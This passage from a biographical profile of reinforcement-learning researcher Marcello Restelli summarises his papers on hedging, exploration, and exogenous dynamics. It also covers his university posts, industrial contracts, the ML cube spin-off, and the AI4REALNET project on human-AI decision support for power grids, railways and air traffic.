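Edoardo Vittori, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also applied reward volatility to options that year. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at an agreed price. A bank that has sold an option trades the asset to offset its possible losses. Under the standard rule, the Black–Scholes delta hedge, the bank holds an amount of the asset that matches the option's sensitivity to the asset's price. The rule assumes continuous trading without costs. Real trades cost money, so a trader has to weigh a closer match against the cost of the trades needed to maintain it.

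Vittori and his co-authors trained a set of agents with different values of λ, which gave a range of compromises between profit and volatility. The agents outperformed the delta hedge and also worked on options and market conditions that differed from those in training. Reward volatility suits this task particularly well because a good hedge keeps each day's profit or loss close to zero.

Other financial tasks do not have this property. Vittori, now at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, co-wrote a paper that points out the problem, *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a trader who has to sell a large holding. The sales push down the price, and the loss is naturally largest at the start, when most of the holding is still unsold. If the trader knows for certain that the losses will be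 3, 2 and 1 on successive days, reward volatility without discounting is still 0.67. An agent that tries to reduce it will distort its selling plan to even out the losses.

They solve this by comparing each day's reward with the expected reward for that day, which makes the risk in this example zero. The new measure never exceeds the old one. It still penalises uncertainty at single steps and, for tasks of fixed length, limits the variance of the return. In such tasks, an ordinary algorithm can in principle find the best policies under the old measure by maximising r minus a multiple of r², but the new measure has no such substitute reward, because the expected reward for each day depends on the policy. Cacciamani and colleagues still regard the original measure as appropriate for hedging.

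### Exploring with memory

Mutti studied what an agent should do before it has any reward to maximise. One answer is to visit all states as evenly as possible, so that the agent has useful experience for whatever task comes later. State entropy measures this evenness. If d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the entropy is −Σ d(s) ln d(s), which is 0 when the agent stays in one state and highest when it spends the same time in each.

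Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) showed in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that, in a single trial, an agent that remembers where it has been can achieve higher entropy than one with a Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state. The earlier finding that a Markovian policy can achieve the highest possible entropy holds only for an average over infinitely many trials.

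For example, suppose an agent starts in a corridor with a room on each side, has time for two visits, and returns to the corridor after each one. An agent with memory goes left and then right, so it spends three of five steps in the corridor and one in each room, for an entropy of 0.95. An agent without memory can't tell the second choice from the first, so the best it can do is pick either room with equal probability each time. In half of all trials it visits the same room twice, which lowers the entropy to 0.67, so its average entropy is 0.81.

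The older objective misses this because it combines the visits from all trials before calculating the entropy. The coin-tossing agent visits each room equally often in the long run, so it also scores 0.95. Mutti and colleagues calculate the entropy of each trial and then average the results. They proved that under this objective some policy with memory and no randomness is always optimal. A Markovian policy is suboptimal whenever it has to randomise to make up for not knowing what has already happened. In the corridor a clock would be enough, since the agent could go left on its first choice and right on its second. When movements are partly random, the agent can't tell from the time alone which room it has visited.

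Finding the best policy with memory is much harder. One method treats every possible history as a separate state and solves the resulting MDP, but this is impractical for large problems. Three states and nine steps give 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences, and ten states over 100 steps give 10¹⁰⁰. A faster method could still exist, but Mutti and his co-authors showed that the problem is NP-hard. A fast general method for finding the best exploration policy would also quickly solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Most computer scientists believe that 3SAT has no fast general solution.

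Their experiments, which they present as illustrations of the theory, used only three states and at most ten steps. In a simplified version of the two rooms, the policy with memory took an ideal route in every run, while the Markovian one often did not. In the second test, where the far state is hard to reach, both policies reached it equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states.

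Practical methods would have to use limited memory. Remembering the last two states is enough in the two-room task, but in the second test any memory shorter than the whole trial causes some loss. The paper also suggests recurrent neural networks, which compress the history into a fixed set of numbers, and tree search, which simulates possible routes from the current state but needs a simulator or a good model. The paper received an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022, which AIRLab lists among Restelli's honours. Its main contribution is theoretical, since it shows that the usual objective ignores a real advantage but offers no scalable way to obtain it.

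### Many explorers at once

Another way to cover the rooms is to run several agents in parallel. If one of two agents always goes left and the other always goes right, their combined visits have an entropy of 0.95, and neither needs memory. *K-Myriad* develops this approach for simulators that run hundreds or thousands of copies of an environment at once. Normally all the copies run the same policy. Vincenzo De Paola and colleagues instead train up to 50 different policies to maximise the entropy of their combined visits. De Paola, the first author, is a doctoral student at the Politecnico who also works for Siemens.

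Fifty separate neural networks would take up too much memory on a graphics processor, so the policies share their first two layers and each has its own small output network. Entropy is hard to calculate when the states are continuous, so the method estimates it from the distances between visited states. The farther a state lies from its near neighbours in the data, the more it adds to the estimate. The neighbours may come from another policy's copy of the environment, which encourages each policy to visit states the others have not visited.

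When given a task with rewards, the agent tries the trained policies and starts ordinary reinforcement learning from the most promising one. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than starting from a random policy or from a single policy trained to explore everything. An earlier version from 2025 handled only small discrete problems and a few agents. Most of the new tests use variations of one simulated four-legged robot, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on very different tasks.

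*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) presents a way to reduce the number of parameters an agent has to search once it has a task. Many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering ten neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives over 3.6 million versions of the same policy. Compressing policies by reproducing their parameters wastes effort on these differences, so the researchers instead match the states that the policies visit. This produces a space with far fewer dimensions, in which nearby points correspond to similar behaviour, so later learning can search it more easily. An earlier approach by Mutti and others reduced the number of policies to consider rather than the number of dimensions needed to describe them.

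## Posts, companies and public statements, 2011 to 2026

### Academic posts

Restelli's CV from about 2018 lists him as an assistant professor. His public biographies do not date his two later promotions, but the first, to associate professor, probably came in 2019. Politecnico di Milano gave him that title in an AIRLab directory entry posted in July 2019 and dated again in December. His department biography also contains the isolated phrase "From 2008 to 2019", which may be left over from a sentence about his time as assistant professor. He was a full professor by May 2026, when he gave a talk at SUPSI, a university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland.

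Several pages about him are out of date. His page at Politecnico di Milano is headed "Full professor", but the biography below still lists him as an associate professor. Coursera's *Marcello Restelli* profile also lists him as an associate professor, and his own homepage still lists him as an assistant professor.

He coordinates the Real-Life Reinforcement Learning Research Lab (RL3), a group within AIRLab that works on theoretical guarantees and applications. RL3 belongs to ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research, and Restelli is an ELLIS Fellow. He also directs AIRIC, an AI research centre at the Politecnico, with Nicola Gatti and Giovanni Miragliotta. AIRIC's staff work on projects such as computer models of physical systems, generative AI and path planning for drones, according to its *Team* page.

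Restelli has been a scientific member of the university's Artificial Intelligence Observatory since 2017. AIRLab gives his title there as "research manager", while SUPSI gives it as "research lead". He has taught the Politecnico's machine learning course since 2015, after teaching robotics from 2006 to 2013.

### Industrial contracts

Restelli's CV lists nine industrial contracts up to 2017, separately from his consulting work. Mussi (2025) gives details of five later ones on which Restelli was a principal investigator. The sums are for whole projects and exclude VAT, except perhaps the Bravonext sum, for which the CV does not mention VAT.

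| Start | Client | Purpose | Months | Sum (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Magic Dreams | Making gaming machines more appealing to players | 5 | 22,500 |
| 2014 | Bravonext | Automatic pricing of airline tickets (with Gatti) | 36 | 520,000 |
| 2016 | Pirelli | Physical and computational models for Cyber Tyre | 12 | 170,000 |
| 2016 | Mediamatic | Optimising online advertising campaigns (with Gatti) | 18 | 110,000 |
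| 2016 | Intesa Sanpaolo | Calibrating models for options on interest-rate swaps | 7 | 60,000 |
| 2016 | Reply | Hedging price adjustments for a firm's own default risk | 6 | 60,000 |
| 2017 | Intesa Sanpaolo | Calibrating models of price adjustments for default and funding costs | 12 | 60,000 |
| 2017 | Pirelli | Estimating tyre wear | 3 | 30,000 |
| 2017 | Eni | Predicting non-productive time (with three others) | 20 | 250,000 |
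| 2019 | Ferrari | Aerodynamic performance | 12 | 70,000 |
| 2019 | RSE | Diagnosing lithium-ion batteries | 12 | 35,000 |
| 2020 | RSE | Diagnosing lithium-ion batteries (with Francesco Trovò) | 12 | 35,000 |
| 2020 | PaxMile | Planning last-mile deliveries (with Edoardo Amaldi) | 8 | 50,000 |
| 2021 | ML cube | Managing learning algorithms for real-time advertising bids (with Gatti and Trovò) | 24 | 84,000 |

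The total is about €1.56 million, a third of it for airline tickets. Pricing fits the bandit problem well, since each price is an action and the seller only learns how customers respond to the price they see. If 30% of visitors buy a ticket at €100 and 24% buy it at €140, the higher price earns €33.60 per visitor, compared with €30. But sales vary so much by chance that the seller would need about 1,750 visitors at each price before this gap reached twice its typical sampling error, and each visitor shown the lower price loses the seller €3.60 on average. Bandit methods try to limit that loss by showing a price less often as evidence against it builds up. Restelli led further work on such methods for airline tickets, and Trovò was a research assistant on it from 2018 to 2020.

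Many of the other contracts involved estimating a quantity, so they called for machine learning more generally. For his master's thesis with Ferrari's Formula 1 team, for example, Mussi reconstructed the air pressure over a whole car from wind-tunnel tests and a few sensors.

### ML cube

Restelli co-founded ML cube, a spin-off of the Politecnico, in 2020 with Trovò and Metelli, his colleagues at AIRLab, and Nicola Caporaso, its chief executive. Restelli is now its scientific adviser. Caporaso was previously managing partner of Kayrhos, a management consultancy, according to The Org's *Nicola Caporaso*. Italchamber's *ML cube* describes Kayrhos as a direct participant in ML cube and the management of the two firms as coordinated. RL3's *Industrial Collaborations* page describes ML cube as part of the Kayrhos group.

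The company's main product is an online platform that monitors machine learning models after clients deploy them. A model can go out of date because the world no longer resembles its training data. The platform analyses the models' performance and recommends retraining, adapting or retiring them, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ML Cube*. The university's description does not include the detection method, but any such system has to deal with two kinds of change.

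One kind of change is in the inputs. If a shop trained its sales model when 20% of visitors used phones and the share is now 60%, the monitor can detect this immediately. The other kind is in how inputs relate to outcomes, for example if phone users start buying half as often. The monitor can confirm this only once it has data on what customers did. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. Over 50 predictions, a rise that size could easily be chance, but over 1,000 it is more than five times the typical sampling error. A monitor that reacts sooner, after fewer predictions, will therefore raise more false alarms.

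Restelli also published *IWDA* with Fedeli, Metelli and Trovò in 2023. The paper uses importance weighting to adapt models to such changes, the same principle that lets an agent reuse data from an old policy. There is no public evidence that the platform uses the paper's method.

ML cube also takes on projects for clients. ML cube (2022) described a simulated Formula 1 driver for testing aerodynamic designs. The system learned from real drivers' data as well as by reinforcement learning, and reused what it had learned on one design when driving another. The company judged the system's performance and style comparable to a human expert's, but it was assessing its own product. ML cube was also the client in the last contract in the table, so Restelli was both a co-founder of the client and one of the project's leaders at the university.

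A related company, AD cube, runs an AI platform for advertisers. Caporaso co-founded it, and ML cube helped develop its model for dividing spending between advertising channels. RL3 includes AD cube among its start-ups and spin-offs, but Restelli has no documented role in the company.

### AI4REALNET

Restelli coordinates the Politecnico's part in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC leads the project. The European Union is contributing almost €4 million and Switzerland €2 million, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Artificial Intelligence* news page. The Politecnico's share of the EU money is €456,250. The project began in October 2023 and runs until the end of March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*.

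The researchers are studying three ways to divide work between people and AI. In the first, people keep full control and AI advises them. In the second, people and AI learn from each other. In the third, AI that people have certified controls the system under human supervision. The EU's project description on CORDIS, *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, lists six use cases across the three kinds of network.

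*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators now respond when a power line is close to overloading. They look for a remedy by hand and check it in a simulator. They can reroute power, change which plants generate it, limit consumption or use batteries. They must choose a remedy early enough for it to work before the deadline. If a line will disconnect at 14:30 and a battery needs ten minutes to respond, the operator has until 14:20 to decide. An AI assistant would suggest remedies and learn from the operator's response. Railway controllers face a similar problem when a delay spreads through a dense timetable, as do air traffic supervisors when they divide the airspace among controllers.

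The project tests its methods in three open-source simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. By September 2025 the researchers had built a tool that displays AI recommendations to operators, and reinforcement learning agents that split control of a power grid or railway into smaller tasks. They had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, and built programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. In February 2026 the project presented its operator interface and several agents for Grid2Op, and said it would release all results as open source (AI4REALNET, 2026).

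CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* states that an agent that learned by imitation outperformed deep reinforcement learning agents, contrary to the usual expectation for reinforcement learning. The agent learned from "soft labels", which spread preference across several actions instead of marking a single one as correct. If two switching operations relieve an overload equally well, for example, each can receive half the weight. The EU summary does not give the size of the advantage. The achievements it reports are tools, simulations and test protocols, so the project has yet to show that operators make better decisions with this help.

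### Gym4ReaL

Restelli's group has also built simulators of its own. Researchers usually test reinforcement learning on games and idealised robots, where an agent can practise without limit and mistakes cost nothing. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, present six environments closer to practical tasks, several of which use real data. Restelli is the last author. The researchers compared standard learning algorithms with simple fixed rules:

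| Task | Learning algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing water from a dam | PPO | Higher return than four rules, with far fewer overflows |
| Running a lift at the end of the working day | Q-learning, SARSA | Shorter waits than three rules |
| Managing a battery in a small power grid | PPO | Higher profit than four rules, but very variable |
| Picking up small objects with a robot arm | PPO | More successful than a fixed action; better picking order than a random one |
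| Trading euros against dollars | PPO, DQN | No consistent gain over holding one position, but steadier daily results |
| Running pumps in a town's water network | DQN | Better and steadier service than four rules |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used successor to trust region policy optimization. Q-learning and SARSA update a table of action values after each step, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network.

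Most of the baseline strategies were weak, such as choosing at random or always releasing the maximum amount of water. The dam data contain decisions by human experts, but the published comparison does not include the experts' performance or the dynamic programming that engineers have long used for reservoirs. The results therefore show that standard algorithms can learn these tasks, but give little evidence of whether they would improve on current practice. Salaorni and colleagues warn that a good score in the suite does not guarantee equal performance in real use. Realistic testing can also be slow, since one simulated episode of the water network takes 73 seconds, compared with 0.007 seconds for trading.

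### Events the agent cannot influence

In five of the six environments, part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a dam operator controls how much water is released but not how much rain falls, and a small investor's trades do not affect the exchange rate. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) shows how much faster an agent can learn if it takes this into account.

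They divide the state into a controllable part c and an exogenous part x, which follows its own course. With a as the action and a prime marking the next step, the transition probabilities become

P(c′, x′ | c, x, a) = P(c′ | c, x, a) × P(x′ | x).

The agent already knows the first factor and has to learn only the second. For a reservoir, the first factor is the rule that the next level equals the current level plus the inflow minus the release. If the level is 50, the inflow 8 and the release 10, the next level is 48. A release of 5 would make it 53 and would not change the next day's rain. From one day's data, the agent can therefore work out what would have happened under every other release, so it doesn't need to try poor actions to gather information.

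The paper contains two algorithms. ExAVI works by building a model:

1. Follow the policy that currently looks best for one episode.
2. Count how often each exogenous state followed each other one.
3. Combine these estimated probabilities with the known rule for the controllable part.
4. Compute the best policy for the combined model, then repeat.

ExAQ is a version of Q-learning and does not estimate the probabilities. After each observed exogenous change, it updates the value of every action in every controllable state that could have accompanied the change. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the state and action that occurred.

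Maran and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total expected return the agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With H steps per episode and X exogenous states, they prove that ExAQ's regret grows at most as √(H⁵XK), ignoring logarithmic factors. The standard Q-learning bound has two more factors under the root, the number of controllable states and the number of actions. In their trading test, an agent holding between 0 and 100 shares chooses how many to hold next, so there are 101 controllable states and 101 actions, and ExAQ's bound is lower by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101. They also prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which regret grows at least as √(XK). The bound's dependence on X and K therefore cannot be improved, but the upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on H.

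The experiments agree with the theory. On a five-by-five grid where a taxi meets random traffic at three points, ExAVI found the best policy within a few episodes, while a standard model-building method took thousands. In the trading test, with 1,000 possible prices, ExAQ converged within 10 to 100 episodes. Q-learning improved slowly, and PPO reached a similar final return but was unstable. But the new algorithms started with knowledge of how the controllable part works, which the others had to learn, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the two parts.

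The assumptions also limit where the method applies. Evaporation depends on the water level, so the reservoir example needs nearly vertical walls or negligible evaporation. A large trader moves prices, and the paper handles this by including the effect in the reward. The agent must also observe all the exogenous variables, and the algorithms need a table of states, which rules out large or continuous problems for now. Restelli and others relied on the same idea in 2021, when they trained a currency-trading agent on historical prices. The new paper states the assumption explicitly and proves how much it helps.

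### Public statements

Restelli's public talks deal with reinforcement learning and its uses. In April 2021 he was the guest on an hour-long episode of the Italian Smarter Podcast, *Ep. 20 Marcello Restelli Reinforcement learning, PoliMi, ML Cube* (2021). The episode's description covers his research, industrial projects and the new company, and contains no opinions on the wider effects of AI. The abstract of his talk at SUPSI on 18 May 2026 is also technical. It lists safety constraints among the conditions that make real tasks difficult, and robustness, scalability and applicability as areas for future work.

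Restelli has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk from AI, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or a pause in AI development.

Restelli has come closest to taking a position on human control in the AI4REALNET paper on human–AI interaction, where he is third of 32 authors. Mussi and colleagues argue that AI in critical infrastructure must be trustworthy, preserve operators' skills and leave people with agency and oversight. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning struggles to scale to large networks. These are the joint views of a group that includes philosophers, psychologists and network operators, and nothing indicates which parts Restelli wrote. In the section of the 2026 paper on exogenous dynamics that covers effects on society, he and his two co-authors state that none needs specific mention.
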